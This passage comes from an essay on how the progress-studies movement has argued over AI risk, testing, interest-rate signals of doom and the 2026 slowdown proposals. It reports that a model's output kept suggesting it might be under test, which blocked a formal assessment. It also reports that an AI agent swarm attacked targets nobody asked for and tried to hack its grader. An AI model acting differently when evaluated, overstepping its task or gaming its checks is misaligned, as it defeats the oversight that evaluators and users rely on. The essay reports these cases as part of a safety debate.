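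The point about China is harder to answer. If one country slows down and its rival doesn't, the world may get the same technology a little later from a less careful developer. Mowshowitz accepted that this could be true. In his made-up example, everyone dies with a probability of 50% if the United States builds the technology and 75% if China does. Building it first might then be the right choice, he argued, but people should admit that they are choosing a 50% chance of death. He also thought that announcing in advance that no deal is possible makes a race more likely, and he doubted that China could make real progress in AI without imitating others. That doubt now looks weaker because Chinese companies have since come much closer to the leading American ones.

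Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen that the United States had to stay ahead. He thought a halt would be unstable because chips and algorithms were improving fast. If the main developers stopped, someone else could soon overtake them with a crash programme. He contrasted such a halt with the arms control of the 1980s, which worked partly because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating.

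But he also thought that advanced AI would be the most powerful weapon ever made, and that nobody yet had a convincing plan for controlling it. His model was the pandemic, when people argued about whether to lock down forever or let the virus spread, and the better answer was to develop vaccines as fast as possible while taking precautions. For AI he proposed

- a crash programme on alignment, with billion-dollar efforts and the best machine-learning researchers in the world, possibly paid for privately
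- independent audits of powerful new models, with a commitment from companies not to deploy one that could cause a catastrophe until it passes safety checks.

He left room for a temporary pause later, if auditors found an imminent danger and researchers were ready to use the time.

Cowen could accept most of this, since he already supports alignment research. He and Aschenbrenner still disagree about how urgent the research is and what happens if it fails. More money may not produce a solution in time, and in that case Aschenbrenner's audits amount to a promise not to deploy. A company that is losing a race has strong reasons to break such a promise, and a government that wants to beat China has reasons to let it.

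Cowen's reply to his critics is recorded mainly in a note by Aschenbrenner. Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not used historical analysis or dealt with the argument about China. Alexander's post does leave China out, but Mowshowitz had discussed it at some length. Aschenbrenner responded to the demand for history by pointing to Cold War false alarms that nearly set off a nuclear war, and to the fate of the Neanderthals after *Homo sapiens* arrived. He thought Cowen was drawing on too recent a period of history.

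### Cowen's position in 2026

Cowen has since become more specific about AI. According to a keynote summary in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he predicts that AI will raise growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because "human bottlenecks" will hold it back. He expects great changes in jobs and status without mass unemployment, and calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. He also signed a statement, discussed in the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring great wealth and large-scale job losses.

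These views are in tension with Cowen's radical agnosticism. In 2023 he said nobody was good at predicting the medium-term effects of a radical technology, and a forecast of 2.5% growth is such a prediction. He could defend it as an extrapolation from how slowly institutions change. But people who worry about AI also extrapolate, from how quickly the systems improve, and he would need a reason to trust his method over theirs.

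Cowen hasn't changed his mind about stopping AI. In a summer 2026 column for The Free Press, he wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow it. He allowed that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, but compared this to the dot-com crash, after which Amazon and Google kept growing. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. The head of a leading AI company was now asking for something Cowen had thought unlikely to happen. Cowen's main argument that month was about money.

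### What investors' bets can reveal

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) reports that Cowen had been challenging people who worry about AI to make forecasts that someone could invest in. The reasoning is that if catastrophe were near, informed people would trade on it and prices would move. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues more generally that prices should be taken seriously because they combine the views of many sophisticated investors who are risking their own money.

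Matthew Yglesias, a policy writer, answered that the worriers do trade and their trades look optimistic. They expect AI to become enormously powerful and think this has some chance of ending in extinction, but the first belief matters more to an investor. The advice he had heard from people concerned about safety was to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, take a job at Anthropic for the stock, or buy options that pay out only if the whole stock market rises a lot. The people who disagree with them about investments are those who think AI is a bubble. He admitted finding it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' view looks so much like optimism.

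Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in 2023 that many of the worried people he knew had bought Nvidia when it was far cheaper. He later founded the AI-oriented hedge fund Situational Awareness, which lost $35 billion in two weeks in July, according to Cowen's summer column. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) attributes the past year's stock market gains mainly to optimism about AI. Those gains are consistent with both Cowen's view and that of the worriers Yglesias describes.

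An investor who dies along with everyone else gets nothing from any portfolio, so she should choose shares based only on the futures in which she survives. Two people who put p(doom) at 5% and 85%, but agree about share prices if humanity survives, should therefore hold the same shares. The more pessimistic person should save less, however, because she has less reason to save for a retirement she doesn't expect to see.

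If many people felt that way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In *Wednesday assorted links* on 16 September, Cowen (2026) passed on a remark from X that in an all-or-nothing scenario "bond interest rates would go to the moon". He added no comment, so it is only a hint of what he thinks.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish had worked out this version of the test in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis. They used a standard formula for interest rates:

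r = ρ + δ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate on a safe loan. ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount future wellbeing just because it comes later. δ is the hazard rate of extinction, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. In models like Jones's, σ equals 1/γ, where γ is the curvature of utility.

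The formula comes from how people choose between spending and saving. They increase their consumption at the rate σ(r − ρ − δ), since they postpone spending only if the interest makes up for their impatience and for the chance that they won't live to spend the money. Setting this rate equal to g and solving for r gives the formula.

Suppose ρ is 1%, g is 2%, σ is 1 and nobody expects extinction. The interest rate is then 3%. A 3% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 6%. A bond that promises $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today at 3% and about $17 at 6%. This 58% loss is close to the 60% chance that humanity goes extinct before the bond pays out.

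The table gives the interest rate for other expectations, keeping ρ at 1%.

| What people expect | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 5% |
| 2.5% growth, no extinction risk | 3.5% | 6% |
| 2% growth, 3% yearly extinction risk | 6% | 8% |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 11% | 21% |
| 10% growth, 3% yearly extinction risk | 14% | 24% |

Interest rates rise if investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe, so this version of the test avoids Yglesias's objection, though it can't distinguish between the two. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real rates in early 2023 were too low for investors to be expecting either within about 30 years. The 2.5% growth that Cowen forecasts would raise rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, much less than 10% growth or a 3% yearly extinction risk would.

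The usual objection is that a bet on extinction can't pay out, because nobody will be around to collect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish partly answer this by pointing out that someone who bets against long-term bonds makes money as soon as other investors become frightened and bond prices fall, which could happen years before any catastrophe. Someone who expects to die can also borrow and spend the money now. But the bet fails if the catastrophe comes without warning, or if other investors never take the danger seriously. Lenders want collateral and regular repayments, which limits how much a worried person can borrow. A small group of people who are right about AI also may not have enough money to move the market for government bonds.

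The interest-rate test could also miss smaller risks. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years. If that catastrophe is extinction and the risk is spread evenly, the hazard rate is about 0.26% a year, which would raise interest rates by about a quarter of a percentage point. Government borrowing and central banks can easily move rates by more than that. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect doom or explosive growth soon, but they can't rule out a risk like the one Aschenbrenner feared.

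## Safety as part of progress, and the movement's divisions over AI

Like Cowen, Jason Crawford is reluctant to put a number on the risk from AI, but he wants people to work on reducing it. He sees safety as a product of progress. Engineers make a technology safe through years of technical work, just as they make it cheap or fast. He explained this view in a June 2024 dialogue with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, who responded as an effective altruist.

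### Fire testing as a model for AI

Crawford's example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation that insurers backed from the 1890s because they had to pay for fires. In his dialogue with Collier, he describes how UL's engineers devised tests and certification standards for electrical components, firefighting equipment and building materials, and says that only this work made the dramatic fall in fires possible. That gives UL too much credit, since cities also rewrote their building codes and people stopped lighting their homes with open flames. But testing did help reduce fires, and it didn't keep electricity out of people's houses.

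Crawford thinks of METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, as a kind of Underwriters Laboratories for AI. METR's job is harder in one respect, because an AI model, unlike an electric cable, may behave differently when it is being tested. Crawford relayed a troubling example on his blog, *The Roots of Progress*, in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found nothing seriously wrong. But the model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment.

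Crawford also reprinted a long statement by Chris Painter of METR, who wrote that "we are not prepared." Models were getting nearly everything right on the question-and-answer tests that evaluators had used to rule out dangerous abilities. The alternatives were rough surveys of researchers or slow and expensive trials with human participants. Painter feared that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in", whereas UL never faced a product that improved faster than its engineers could write tests.

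In the dialogue, Crawford supported thorough testing of models before release and monitoring afterward. He wanted companies to adopt something like responsible scaling policies, in which they commit to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability. He also wanted society to harden itself against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them.

He opposed new government agencies for AI, especially any that must approve systems before release or expect developers to prove them safe. He also opposed licences for AI chips, computing clusters and training runs. Enforcing these licences worldwide would take what he called a "draconian global tracking regime".

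Under this programme, evaluators could find a danger, but no official could stop the release. UL's certificates mattered partly because insurers and city inspectors could require them. Collier thought competent regulators can be good for an industry, citing aviation. American officials must certify a new airliner design before it carries passengers, and flying has become very safe. Crawford's counterexample would be nuclear power, where he wants the American regulator to start approving some plants. Collier agreed that the United States had badly overregulated nuclear power. An AI agency could turn out like the aviation regulator or the nuclear one.

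### Whether to put a number on the danger

Crawford told Collier that people in the progress movement often refuse to give a p(doom) because the question involves too many unknown unknowns. Collier herself objected that the number combines human extinction with a future in which AI keeps people on Earth in a kind of nature reserve, and that it can create a false sense of rigour.

But she didn't accept that the risk is unknowable. Most arguments for it are based on how existing technologies might perform over the next few years or decades. She said that calling the outcome unknowable means claiming that nobody can tell whether we are heading for a technological singularity or a few more centuries of business as usual. Someone could instead argue that the case against doom is overwhelming, which would be a claim about AI that people could check against the evidence.

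A survey of AI researchers gives both Crawford and Jones some support. Noah Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The average was between 15% and 20%. The median can double with the wording, so it isn't precise, as Crawford would expect. But even 5% is about as much risk as Jones's middle case allows in exchange for faster growth alone.

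Crawford's list of policies also implies a rough judgement about the danger. Someone who wants companies to pay for testing but opposes licences must think that the risk justifies testing but not licences, or that licences wouldn't reduce it much. He can make that judgement without stating a probability, but this makes it harder for others to see what would change his mind.

Effective altruists like explicit estimates partly because they compare uses of the same money. Collier said that each dollar kept from the best global health charities means about one three-thousandth of a life not saved. A $3 million grant for speculative research would therefore have to do more good than saving about 1,000 people. Crawford, who calls himself neither a utilitarian nor an altruist, doesn't start from that comparison. He says he wants to live in a world of progress and wants the same for everyone he cares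 about. Collier is an altruist and more or less a utilitarian, but she isn't a longtermist, and her concern about AI is with the next few decades.

### Is progress fragile?

Crawford thinks effective altruists treat progress as nearly unstoppable. On that view, even the strongest opposition might only slow it a little, gaining a decade or two to prevent extinction. He believes progress depends on people's efforts and can stop. Most inventive periods were brief, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going.

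He blames public attitudes for part of the recent stagnation and complains that effective altruists rarely discuss them. When they do, he says, they talk about "coordination" problems. He found this an odd description of the San Francisco crowd that had recently set fire to a Waymo self-driving car.

Collier replied that electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly date from the 1880s to the 1930s, when people's lives were changing faster than ever before and many were frightened. She suspects that the optimism about technology in the 1950s came from stability. If she is right, the better films and school lessons about progress that Crawford recommends may not reassure people while AI is changing their lives.

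Progress in general could be fragile even if progress in AI isn't. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. A country can struggle to approve power stations or new medicines while its AI companies advance quickly. Crawford's history of stagnation is a good reason to speed up those approvals, but it has little bearing on whether to speed up AI.

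### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Collier thought Crawford was treating progress as something society can only speed up or slow down. Under differential technological development, society could instead pursue, for example, more vaccines for neglected tropical diseases and fewer tools for making bioweapons. Crawford agreed that people can and should steer technology, but he questioned how anyone could know in advance which technologies will do more harm than good, or which programmes will promote the right ones. He had heard many people recommend steering in the abstract and far fewer work out what to do in a particular field. Without that detail, he said, the idea quickly turns into a call to slow down or stop.

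Collier gave an example that supports his case, from the essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea. Bostrom thought people might need to build human-level AI faster so that it could protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Many people who now want to steer technology would give the opposite advice.

But some protective technologies are useful under many forecasts. Collier pointed to projects that the biologist Kevin Esvelt works on, including security checks for machines that make DNA, wastewater monitoring for new viruses, and germicidal ultraviolet light. Wastewater monitoring can detect an outbreak whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI model. Crawford supports all of these. He likes ultraviolet light because it could nearly eliminate respiratory disease, while effective altruists like it as a defence against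 engineered pandemics.

AI itself is harder to divide up. Collier listed better safety evaluations and methods for getting useful work out of AI systems that might be dangerous. Those methods also make the systems more commercially valuable, so they may speed up the development that worries her.

### Crawford since the dialogue

Crawford has since finished *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, his book-length philosophy of progress, published online chapter by chapter. In a chapter on what he calls the unlimited horizon, he predicts that AI will promote humanity into management, with people setting goals and checking results while AI systems do the work, and that people will eventually move up again to governance.

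In early 2026 Crawford tried this himself by building apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A year earlier, he had directed an AI tool line by line to write a script for his workout records. Now he described what he wanted and left the coding to several agents at once. His first app became buggy, and he found that the agent had not been writing automated tests. He then had the agents write tests before the code, put every change through review, and keep experiments away from real data. This illustrates his account of safety on a small scale, since familiar engineering practices made a powerful tool more reliable. He added that he could supervise the agents only because of his long experience in the software business.

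In his February 2026 notes, Crawford took the danger of misaligned AI seriously. Research from Anthropic had suggested that failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing a wrong goal. Crawford agreed that people had underrated accidents. But he expected AI to become more coherent, and so better at pursuing a wrong goal, and he found that classic scenario no less worrying than before.

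His policy instincts had changed little. Under the heading "Now is the time to improve security and institutions", he reprinted Séb Krier's list of defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. In a section on regulation that kills creativity, he quoted the policy writer Dean Ball's attack on a New York bill that would have required estate agents who use AI to carry out a yearly impact assessment.

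### Nielsen and the Collisons

Michael Nielsen, who wrote the 2018 essay on scientific productivity with Patrick Collison, is much more worried than Crawford. He worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt that he should have, and considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book about neural networks offline. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will discover "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably find some if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen much sooner.

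The risk depends heavily on how many people could use such a recipe. Suppose each person with the means has a one in 10 million chance of using it in a given year. The hazard rate is then 0.01% a year if 1,000 people have the means, and nearly 10% if a million do.

Nielsen doesn't think that aligning AI would be enough. An obedient superintelligence could still do immense harm for a dictator or a doomsday cult, because the danger comes from the power it gives whoever directs it. He also describes "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technologies people had. The only protection might be to suppress the branch of science that leads to them. Such recipes would be an exception to Crawford's account of safety, which assumes that engineers can build a defence if they work at it.

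It is hard to test whether such recipes exist. Nielsen admits that if people can describe a danger in detail, discovering it doesn't take a superintelligence, and that those who can imagine a workable recipe are wise to keep quiet. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because they know how much can remain undiscovered in the physical world. That may explain part of the disagreement within progress studies, but it gives economists little reason to change their minds.

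John Collison, Patrick's brother and co-founder at Stripe, raised the opposite worry when he interviewed Amodei in August 2025, suggesting that slowed progress might be the larger risk. He may not believe this himself, as he was speaking as an interviewer. Neither his question nor Nielsen's essay is evidence of what Patrick thinks.

### The slowdown calls of 2026

The pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came largely from inside the industry. In July, Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and his announcement spread around the world. Amodei's essay followed within days. Smith notes that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind,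 quickly agreed with Amodei.

Amodei was reacting both to the faster pace of AI and to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The incident is also a reason for caution about Crawford's picture of humans as managers, since these agents pursued their task in ways their managers had not approved.

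Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
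3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

He doesn't want to halt training, and he thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

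The embedded evaluators resemble the testing that Crawford praised in 2024. The international step would need some way to check what other countries are doing, which is closer to the global tracking he opposed. His February notes came seven months before Amodei's essay, so they don't show how he would weigh the evaluators against the international step.

Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Jones's figures help estimate that harm. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.5% of people now living. Someone who counts only those people, and counts each death equally, should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about five points. Including lost economic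 growth would raise these thresholds, while counting years of life instead of deaths would lower them, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old.

Amodei disagrees with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a longer slowdown. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the risk depends on how developers and societies act. Replying for the project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

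Within the progress movement, James Pethokoukis reacted sharply to the most radical proposals. He hosts the podcast *Faster, Please!* and is an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he criticized the call for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he attributed to people's aversion to the risk and disruption of a dynamic economy. The abundance movement is closely related to progress studies and wants governments to make it easier to build housing and energy. Senator Bernie Sanders was then drafting a ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Amodei's plan is far milder, and someone could reject the ban and still support embedded evaluators.

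The Institute for Progress published a plan to double the American lead over China a month after Amodei's essay. The institute could still support a slowdown, because a country with a longer lead can use more of that time for safety. But a plan to extend the lead may also encourage China to race.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger who is close to the movement, was more sympathetic to the September calls. He wanted both the sceptics and China to be "properly scared" of AI. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, counted libertarians and techno-optimists among five groups that opposed the slowdown, along with the Trump administration, investors, China hawks and progressives who thought AI didn't work. He also cited polls showing that most Republicans and most Democrats worried about existential risk from AI and thought it was moving too fast. Crawford had told effective altruists in 2024 that they neglected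 public opinion, which two years later favoured slowing down.

Smith's own greatest fear is that people could use AI to design deadly pathogens, a danger much like Nielsen's recipes for ruin. He wrote about it in August and considers it the most pressing issue facing humanity. By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) was increasingly sceptical that people should be arguing about self-improving AI and whether to pace it. In December, *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) discussed how people could respond to AI-designed pathogens. His co-author, the technology writer Ramez Naam, had spoken at the 2025 Progress Conference and had argued on Smith's blog that no intelligence explosion was imminent. If existing models can help design such a pathogen, slowing the next ones won't remove the danger, and the defences that Crawford and Collier both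 support become more urgent.
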